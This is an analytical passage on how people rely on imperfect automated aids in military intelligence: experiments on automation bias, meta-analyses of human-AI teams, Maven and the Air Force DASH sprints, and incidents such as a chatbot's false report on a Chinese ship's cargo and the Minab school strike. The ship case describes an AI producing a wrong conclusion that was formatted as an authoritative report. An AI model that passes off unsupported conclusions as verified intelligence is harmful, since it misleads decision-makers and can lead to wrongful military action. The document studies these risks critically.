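An aid that was right 50 per cent of the time could help identify ships because there were seven possible answers. If its errors were spread evenly over the other six, the ship it named would be six times as likely to be correct as any other. The West Point aircraft task had only two possible answers, so advice that was right half the time was no more useful than a coin toss. The T was also easy to check. A participant could look inside the box, see an off-centre crossbar and move on, so a false box did little harm.

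The percentages measure different things. Setter's 80 per cent was the share of the program's marks that were correct, and doesn't measure how many targets it left unmarked. Gastelum's 80 per cent was the share of all images on which the aid was right, including those where it was right to mark nothing. A buyer who required "at least 70 per cent" would need to specify which measure that referred to.

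Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they then relied on the aid so that they could attend to other tasks. This suggests that the threshold would be higher on a busy watch floor than in an experiment with one task and no interruptions. The 70 per cent figure is useful as a warning that a mediocre aid can do harm, but using it as a pass mark would mean rejecting some aids that help and approving some that don't.

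### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

Gastelum and colleagues planted the aid's errors themselves, so they could count both misses and false alarms. Participants caught false alarms more often than misses. They could reject a false alarm just by looking inside a box, but to catch a miss they had to distrust the aid when it marked nothing and search the whole image.

Participants often overlooked more than half of the targets that the aid had missed. In a separate test without an aid, they misjudged only 28 per cent of the images that contained a target. The people and images were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that people search less when an aid flags nothing than when they work without one. Setter calls the failure to scan unmarked objects "attentional tunnelling".

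Gastelum and colleagues recommend tuning a program to produce more false alarms and fewer misses. They studied nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity and missing a facility matters far more than checking a false alarm. They also expect a senior colleague to review anything the program flags.

Older research on radar displays suggests the opposite. In a 1986 study described by See and colleagues, operators working unaided correctly identified the target 67 per cent of the time. An aid that produced three false alarms per image did not change that figure, but it rose to 90 per cent with one false alarm per image and 93 per cent with none. In a 1980 study, an aid that always marked the target improved performance only when it added no more than one false alarm. Its users said that too few false alarms also made them uneasy.

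False alarms can do more damage than misses when people have another task to do. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, participants did a tracking task while an aid monitored a system for failures. An aid prone to misses mainly led them to watch the system more closely themselves, while one prone to false alarms made them slower to respond to its alerts and less willing to relax when it gave none. The aid prone to false alarms also harmed overall performance more.

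These results are compatible if checking an alert is harder in some tasks than in others. Someone with a single image and nothing else to do can dismiss a false box with little effort, but an operator flying an aircraft or an analyst with 444 reports has to take attention away from other work to check each false alarm.

The rarity of real targets changes the calculation much more. Suppose retuning a program raises its hit rate from 80 to 95 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 per cent.

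| | 100 images, half with a target | 10,000 clips, ten with a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hits | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra false alarms | 4 | about 800 |
| False alarms per extra hit | about 0.5 | about 530 |

If each false alarm takes 20 seconds to dismiss, each extra launcher found takes about three hours of an analyst's time. That may be worthwhile for a missile launcher but far too long for a parked lorry. An experiment in which half the images contain a target can't show whether the extra time is justified, because under those conditions the retuned program looks better by almost any measure.

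Rarity also changes how people search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects without an aid, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner, and an aid that is nearly always correct when it flags nothing gives them a further reason to stop.

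None of the aided imagery experiments here shows how large the combined effect is. See and colleagues put a launcher in every image, and each of Setter's images held at least ten objects, several of them targets. An analyst who watches a valley for a month to see one launcher encounters targets far less often, and she could perform much worse than the participants in these experiments, with or without a program's help.

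### Organising the facts or recommending an answer

Boxes leave the decision to the person, but some military displays also recommend which target to attack and with what. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared the two kinds of help in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Their 18 participants used a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, which covers the steps from detecting an enemy to firing on it. They had limited time to choose an enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it.

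One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions and left the participant varying amounts of choice. Each was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time, and participants also did the task without any aid. When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did alone.

When the aids with 80 per cent reliability were wrong, participants' accuracy fell further with the three that recommended decisions than with the one that organised information. When the aids with 60 per cent reliability were wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds. Eighteen people is a small sample for comparing so many conditions, but a sensible explanation for the pattern is that people given organised facts still have to compare the options, and may notice a fact that doesn't fit, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. They have more reason to skip it when the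 aid is more reliable, so they are less likely to question that aid when it is wrong.

Gastelum and colleagues found a similar pattern 15 years later with simple boxes. As the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 95 per cent, participants answered faster and caught a smaller share of its errors. But participants' overall accuracy kept rising, so the most accurate aid was the best one for this task, despite Zerilli's warning about highly reliable AI.

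They also compared online participants with a few nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories. Both groups looked for cooling towers in photographs, with a simulated aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Correct output helped both groups. Wrong output made the online participants less accurate than they were with no aid, but did the specialists no measurable harm. By contrast, the Sandia document reviewers accepted wrong "unclassified" labels in their own field. Expertise may protect people mainly where it makes checking easy. An expert recognises a cooling tower at a glance, but has to work to decide whether a paragraph is classified.

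### Four drones and one operator

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues varied how much a program decided in a simulated surveillance mission. They analysed results from 41 people with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had no experience with drones. Each person supervised four drones for five minutes at a time, labelled soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then chose a safe route for a convoy.

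The drones detected soldiers by themselves in every condition, missing two per mission. In the three conditions where they also suggested or chose labels, they got two labels wrong. They were therefore about 92 per cent reliable at each task, and participants knew the approximate figure.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the program did about labels | Nothing | Suggested one | Selected one for the person to confirm | Filed one, which the person could change |
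| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| People who chose a wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Accuracy was four percentage points higher under consent than under advice, and workload was noticeably lower, even though the program's labels were equally accurate in both. Under consent, the label was already selected, so agreeing took one fewer step. Under time pressure, this small saving in effort seems to have produced the improvement. The wording also differed, and telling participants that the drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy may invite more doubt than telling them it has "marked" him as one.

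Participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected under veto, when the program had already filed the labels. They also found fewer of the soldiers that the drones had missed, though they had more time to look. On their own, the drones would have correctly identified 22 of 26 soldiers, or about 85 per cent. If the scores count all 26, people working under consent or veto corrected about one of the program's four errors per mission.

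Rebensky and colleagues favour consent because it combined high accuracy with better correction of errors. That is reasonable for this task, but the convoy routes add little support, because a difference of four wrong choices to none among 41 people could easily be chance. The team also excluded six participants for extreme scores on trust or on how often they took their own photographs. These people were the most likely to rely on a program far too much or far too little, so the results may understate both problems. The manual condition included automatic detection, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these arrangements is better than a person with four plain video feeds.

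The study also illustrates how the 70 per cent figure has become a rule. Rebensky and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon for the claim that an aid must be more than 70 per cent reliable for operators to keep using it. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 finding, however, was about performance, and the danger below the threshold is that operators keep using the aid.

### Simulated aids and real detectors

Researchers simulated nearly all these aids and scheduled their errors in advance. The exception was the 1990s radar algorithm, which looked for bright spots. Current detectors learn from labelled pictures. Like a filter trained on last year's reports, they tend to fail on things their training did not cover, such as a new camouflage net, snow on a familiar vehicle or an unusual camera angle.

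Two detectors with the same hit rate can differ in how many launchers they reveal to an analyst. Suppose 100 clips show launchers, and each detector flags 90 of those clips. The first misses ten clips at random, so it will almost certainly flag at least one clip of any launcher that appears in ten. The second misses all ten clips of one launcher under an unfamiliar net, so the analyst never learns that the launcher exists.

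Clustered errors could also be easier to manage, because an analyst can learn that a program performs poorly in snow. Rebensky's team moved the errors from drone to drone so that none was consistently worse, which is good experimental practice but left participants no pattern to learn. Experiments with scheduled errors are better evidence about people's habits, such as neglecting unmarked areas, than about how many of a current detector's errors people would miss.

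Newer maritime studies have begun to build more realistic tests. In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) reported what 27 people thought of an automated pilot on a simulated ship-hunting flight, but not how well the participants identified ships. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) measured how people classify ships before introducing an aid called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from people's decisions and estimates when it is likely to be wrong.

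The 35 participants, mostly university students, sorted 30 ships at a time into friendly, uncertain and suspect by counting how many of seven features looked suspicious. After the researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores, participants were right 80.8 per cent of the time. Most errors understated how suspicious a ship was. In the three main scenarios, participants recognised at least 95 per cent of the friendly ships but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones, usually calling the rest uncertain. When they called a ship suspect, they were right more than nine times in ten.

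The next phase will add the aid, Cognitive Shadow, and this baseline allows a fair comparison. Schulze and colleagues plan to train the aid on the baseline decisions, but the task doesn't require learning from people, because a short program that counted the suspicious features would classify every ship correctly. If the aid is trained on the decisions of people who call suspect ships uncertain, it may learn to do the same. A cautious officer who checked her answer against the aid's would then find that the two matched.

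## Do an analyst and a machine together outperform either alone?

A machine cannot correct an analyst's mistakes if it makes the same ones, so whether the two make a good team depends on where each goes wrong as well as how often. It also depends on the baseline for comparison.

An analyst and a machine are complementary if together they outperform whichever of them is better alone. This is a stricter test than comparing the team only with the unaided analyst, which shows whether the machine helped her, or only with the machine, which shows whether she improved on its performance. A team can easily do better than the unaided analyst and still do worse than the machine alone.

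### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an analyst and a program each judge whether 100 drone clips show a rocket launcher. As in the invented example of the student who underrated her aid, the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 72 | 8 |
| Analyst wrong | 18 | 2 |

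The analyst and the program disagree about 26 clips, and the program is right about 18 of those, or 69 per cent. If the analyst accepts the program's answer in a random half of the disagreements, the team gets 85 clips right: the 72 that both judge correctly, plus 9 where the program is right and 4 where she is. Alone, she would get 80 right and the program would get 90. If she always accepted the program's answer, the team would also get 90 right, but she would contribute nothing. If she always chose the correct answer when they disagreed, the team would get 98 right and miss only the two clips that both misjudge.

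To beat the program, the analyst must correct more errors than she introduces. She is right in only 31 per cent of the disagreements, so overruling the program at random would introduce more than two errors for each one it corrected. She needs a way to tell when she is likely to be right. For example, she may know that a building site near the valley takes deliveries of long pipes. If she overrules the program on ten clips and is right about six of them, the team reaches 92.

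The ceiling of 98 depends on the errors being independent. In the table below, the analyst is still right 80 per cent of the time and the program 90 per cent, but more of their errors fall on the same clips.

| Clips both misjudge | Clips they disagree about | Program right when they disagree | Right when they agree | Result if she gives way half the time | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
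| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 97% | 85 | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 78% | 93% | 85 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 89% | 85 | 90 |

In the last row, the analyst also makes every mistake the program makes, so even perfect choices cannot improve on the program. Shared errors are likely in intelligence work because the analyst and the program often start from the same material. A bad translation or a lying informant can mislead both.

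As an analyst and a program share more errors, they also disagree less often. The analyst could easily take this as a sign that the program is working well, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they are more often wrong together.

### Deciding and creating

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of older experiments. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, the review used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

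On average, human-machine teams outperformed unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 74th percentile of unaided people. However, teams did worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), which would put the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

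The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and teams fell short of the better performer by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, teams beat the better performer by 0.19. The evidence for this gain is weak because it comes from only 34 results and the uncertainty range includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that much creative work includes routine parts that a machine can do, leaving the person to supply the ideas.

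Labelling a shape as a truck is a decision task, while writing two pages of background on an armed group is mostly a creative one. Drafting a key judgement is harder to classify, because the analyst can word it in many ways but must also decide whether, for example, the group moved the rockets. An agency that introduced a drafting tool might therefore get better-written reports with worse conclusions.

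Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Teams outperformed both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They did well, because if their errors were independent of the AI's, the most they could have achieved by choosing between its answers and their own was about 95 per cent. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the same assumption, they settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, whereas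 always accepting its answer would have settled 69 per cent correctly.

According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. This is discouraging for report processing, because agencies have most reason to buy a program for work it does better than their staff. On that work, the analyst gains most from the program but is also most likely to reduce its accuracy.

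The experiments do not show that agencies should remove the analyst, because they usually measured one thing, such as accuracy, and counted all errors alike. An analyst who prevented one strike on the wrong house and mislabelled five parked lorries would lower the team's accuracy but still be worth having. The law or the agency's rules may also require a person to decide, in which case the useful comparison is between aided and unaided analysts.

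The pooled results also omit tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, and sorting a night's 10,000 reports may be such a task. A realistic baseline for it would be an analyst who read a few hundred reports chosen at random or by a simple keyword search.

### Stronger models, the same shortfall

Nearly all those experiments used AI from before ChatGPT. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated 26 October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

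Teams again did better than unaided people, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine, by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but this is not good evidence that teams are getting worse, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the tasks differ. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person improved on what the AI would have produced. The gain over unaided people combines speed, accuracy and quality in one number. A tool that made people faster but no more accurate would add to that gain, so the gain is not evidence of better judgement.

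AI agents did most of the work on the review, including choosing the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check further samples. Its decisions matched 83 per cent of those made about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. These checks were small, and the researchers warn that different models may make similar mistakes, so the second model could have missed some of the agents' errors.

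Small experiments also appear to have reported larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models that were a year or more old. It cannot establish how people work with the strongest models of late 2026.

Better models will not necessarily produce complementarity, because as a program improves, the analyst has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule it wrongly. Suppose the program in the clip example improves from 90 to 97 per cent accuracy while the analyst stays at 80. She could then correct at most 2.4 errors in 100 clips, down from eight. If she still gave way in half the disagreements, the team would get 88.5 clips right, up from 85. But it would fall 8.5 clips short of the program alone, compared with five before.

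Giving the person and the machine different parts of a task may work better than having both answer the same question. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't, whether measured against the person alone or against the better of the person and the machine working alone. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The experiments being compared differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. People recruited through online task sites gained less from AI than other participants, which gives some reason to hope that trained analysts would gain more than the average suggests.

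### Good days and bad days

A team's average performance can hide how it performs when the aid fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work to do while the automation worked, but those who had relied on more of it did worse when it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

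They measured the pattern with rank correlations, in which +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after the automation failed. In experiments where the automation chose actions as well as analysing information, the figure after a failure was −0.90. That last figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is not a strong argument against letting software propose conclusions.

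These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, so they cannot show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose a more automated system raises accuracy from 85 to 92 per cent when it works, and lowers it from 75 to 50 per cent when it fails. Average accuracy would still be higher with that system unless it failed more than about 22 per cent of the time. An agency might reject it anyway if the failures were likely to come in a crisis, when the adversary had just changed its codes and equipment.

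The −0.34 is also based on failures in which the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. An analyst knows she has to read the originals when her summarising tool goes offline, but not when it has dropped a caveat. The result is therefore better evidence about losing track of a situation than about accepting a plausible mistake.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the lumberjack effect with a study of expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They did not find the trade-off described by the effect and concluded that the idea was of little use to designers of complex systems.

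In their reply, Wickens and colleagues point out that the failure in the simulator was in the plant's pressure relief system, while the aid that guided operators through their procedures kept working. Operators with a working aid might well handle a plant fault better, but this is little evidence of what they would do if the aid itself were wrong. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings pointed towards the trade-off. The defence is convincing, but it does not show that the effect occurs among experts. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is still an open question.

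### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known American claim about military human-machine teams concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that grew out of Project Maven. It combines data from many sensors, highlights possible targets in images, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people in its cell compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one.

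This claim is about how many people it takes to reach a given output, and the figures do not show how many of the targets were correct. Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based her account on watching one development exercise in June 2023 and on interviews with members of the corps, defence officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system or had used it.

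The comparison is also between exercises and a war 20 years earlier. Satellites, communications and computers improved greatly in that time, so some of the saving would probably have happened without AI. Probasco describes the process without the software as manual and inefficient, and says that army fire support units lacked easy access to satellite images. Giving them the images and a shared digital form for approving strikes could save a lot of work even if the program never recognised a target. The staff counts may not be comparable either, because the cell of 20 might exclude engineers and analysts elsewhere who supported it.

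Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for the claim that units using Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. A reduction from 2,000 people to 20 is also a factor of 100, so they probably reported a saving in staff as a saving in time and added the word "accurately".

Probasco also reports that the army hopes units using Maven could make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. With 20 people each deciding alone, that would leave 72 seconds per decision, and at that speed the team's accuracy would depend heavily on the program's. Soldiers told her that they once noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. That is encouraging, but it is an anecdote about a fault they happened to notice.

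Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people identified tanks more accurately than Maven did. The comparison was between people alone and the machine alone, so it does not show how well a soldier using Maven would do. The two together might outperform either alone, because in the 2024 meta-analysis teams were most likely to beat both members when the person was the better of the two. A soldier who recognises tanks well could use Maven to search more ground and reject its mistakes herself. The comparison is old and may not hold for the detectors in use now.

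### The Air Force's sprints

The US Air Force has run a more direct series of tests, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, military staff and software companies spend about two weeks building and testing tools for planning operations. These tools propose actions, which is a later step than most intelligence work, though one sprint included gathering intelligence on an unfamiliar signal.

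Most of the published results come from the Air Force. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes the project's leader as saying, after the first sprint in 2025, that the tools could greatly reduce decision time and improve decision quality. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved in the experiments. The next two sprints produced numerical results.

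| | People without the tools | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **DASH 2: matching a weapon to a target** | | |
| Time | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| Plans | 3 | 10 |
| **DASH 3: planning a wider operation** | | |
| Time | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Plans judged workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH 2 figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than people, and Claude's figures suggest that this number combines speed and volume. The software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. The software also produced ten plans to the people's three, so it took 0.8 seconds per plan compared with 320.

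Neither measures how quickly a team reaches a plan it can use. The general said that some of the software's plans would not have worked, for example because they called for a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. If someone had to spend a minute checking each plan for such mistakes, the ten plans would take about ten minutes in all, and the team would be about five times faster per plan instead of 400. The two most productive companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At a minute each, checking the 300 or so solutions to a single problem would take five hours.

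The department also stated that the software's accuracy was "on par" with people's. This is compatible with the general's complaint, because people's plans can fail too. The department reported that the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, which is the right way to test whether the tools help. But the times and numbers that officials published describe the software's output, not the team's finished work.

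DASH 3, a September 2025 experiment with American, Canadian and British personnel, gave the strongest result for accuracy. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as people's. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form the software could use.

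Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also favours the machines. When six companies compete, the winner tends to look good partly through luck or because the problems happened to suit it. A fairer test would compare the winning tool with the best human crew on new problems. Neither article gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing plans was one of 13 steps towards an order that units could carry out.

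DASH 3's headline result compares people alone with machines alone. Its published figures do not include the share of workable plans from people using the tools, which would show whether the team did better than either alone. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. If people completed these correctly, the team may have done better than both.

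Mistakes also matter less when choosing among plans than when answering yes or no. Suppose the software offers 100 plans, 97 of them workable, and a reviewer rejects two of the three bad ones but also a tenth of the good ones. She would be left with about 88 plans, nearly 99 per cent of them workable. Rejecting good plans would do little harm because she needs only one. An analyst deciding whether a group moved its rockets has only one correct answer to choose, so DASH may overstate how much teaming would help with intelligence judgements.

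The most recent sprint, in July 2026, used a better design than the headline comparison from DASH 3. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded crews' performance with and without the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the laboratory's work on DASH, concluded that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental capacity. Henley's article gives no figures for speed, workload or accuracy. If the laboratory also scored the tools' plans before anyone edited them, it could tell whether the crews' edits made them better or worse.

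## What has happened when machine-processed intelligence guided operations?

Researchers can plant errors in an experiment and count who catches them, but errors in real operations usually come to light only when something goes wrong or nearly does. Even then, the people involved may have good reasons to keep quiet. Journalists or official investigators have described a few cases in enough detail to examine the software's role. In any of these cases, people may have trusted the software too much, but bad data, time pressure or commanders' orders may be a better explanation.

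### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on both public information and secret signals intelligence, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for making nuclear weapons. In a second step, the analyst had AI write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the interception.

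This account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive published on 18 September. It relies on unnamed sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Both points are clear from the paragraphs reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and the summary in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

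| Claim | Unnamed sources behind it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One |

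Other outlets made the evidence look stronger than it was. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the claims about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributes the two quotations in the fourth row to different people. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* changes the suspected components to nuclear arms. All of these outlets were repeating CNN's report, so they count as one source.

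CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say where the ship was bound. TechRadar adds that it is not known which checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had misread the material. These accounts also do not explain what made officials look again. The Defense Department neither confirmed nor denied the story. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to rigorous verification.

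On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that the analyst trusted the chatbot too much. The officials who reopened the report found the mistake in time to stop the operation, so somebody could probably have found it earlier. But the officers who received the report may not have known that AI was involved. Ynetnews points out that the second use of AI put the chatbot's conclusion into a format that decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, so if the officers made a mistake, it was to trust that format.

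The other explanations have some support. Intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express, but none is quoted as saying that this analyst was rushed. The Daily Beast reports that AI tools vary between government organisations and that there are no common rules for checking their output. The manifest may also have been vague or false.

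People can make this mistake without a chatbot. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none on board. The public accounts don't show whether the chatbot in 2026 caused an error that a careful analyst would have avoided or made a familiar kind of error faster.

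### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's investigation, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. However, Shalev reports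 that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, describes this as intentionally targeting a school building. That wording could mislead, because people can aim a missile at a building without knowing it is a school. The mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a different charge from deliberately attacking civilians.

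Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the U.S. strike on an Iranian school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency material that had never been updated to show the school, according to Military Times. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that the agency's database still listed the building as a military site. But someone on the American side may have known it was a school. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note identifying one target as a school. If both accounts are right, the people who needed this information either never received it or overlooked it.

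The role of Maven, the targeting program that the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, is much less certain. The most specific claims come from a Bloomberg investigation in September, as summarized by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti and relayed by 72news, a Russian site. According to that summary, planners used Maven in identifying a thousand targets for the first wave of strikes, and the program contained wrong and outdated information about the school. Focus, a Ukrainian magazine, also says the Pentagon relied on outdated data, satellite pictures and Maven, among other things.

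These claims are compatible with very different accounts of the strike:

- Maven may have found the building in the old database and proposed it as a target, and an officer may have accepted the proposal.
- Planners may have taken the building from an existing list, and used Maven only to manage the strike.
- Maven may have displayed the note about the school, and a busy officer may have missed it.

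Over-trust in the program would be central to the first account and almost irrelevant to the second. In the third, an officer would have done better by relying on the program more. According to Particle.news, Cooper has said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strike. But approving a target is different from verifying it. Military Times reports that people asking about the strike were still waiting for an official answer on whether a person had checked this target's accuracy.

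The scale of the attack would have made checking difficult. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though staff may have prepared many of these targets months before and had longer to check them. But even if 999 out of 1,000 database entries were correct, a list of 1,000 targets would contain one wrong entry on average. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

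Outdated data can lead to the same kind of disaster without AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, but the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its former address. Bad data and a failure to check it explain both this strike and the one in Minab better than trust in a machine does. Software may have made the Minab strike more likely by letting planners work through more targets than they could check, but nobody has published evidence of how that target was chosen.

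*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. 72news reports dozens of adjustments to Maven, including new public data on where civilians are and an AI check of what a building is used for. The new data is the more promising change, because an outside source could have revealed the school, whereas a program that reread the old database would have repeated the mistake. Some defence officials and experts have warned privately that another strike like the one in Minab remains likely. The adjustments aren't evidence that Maven caused the strike, since its managers would want to fix it even if it had only passed on somebody else's error.

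### Lavender and the rules in Gaza

The dispute over the Israeli system Lavender is about how commanders used a program that they reportedly knew made errors. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage of the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

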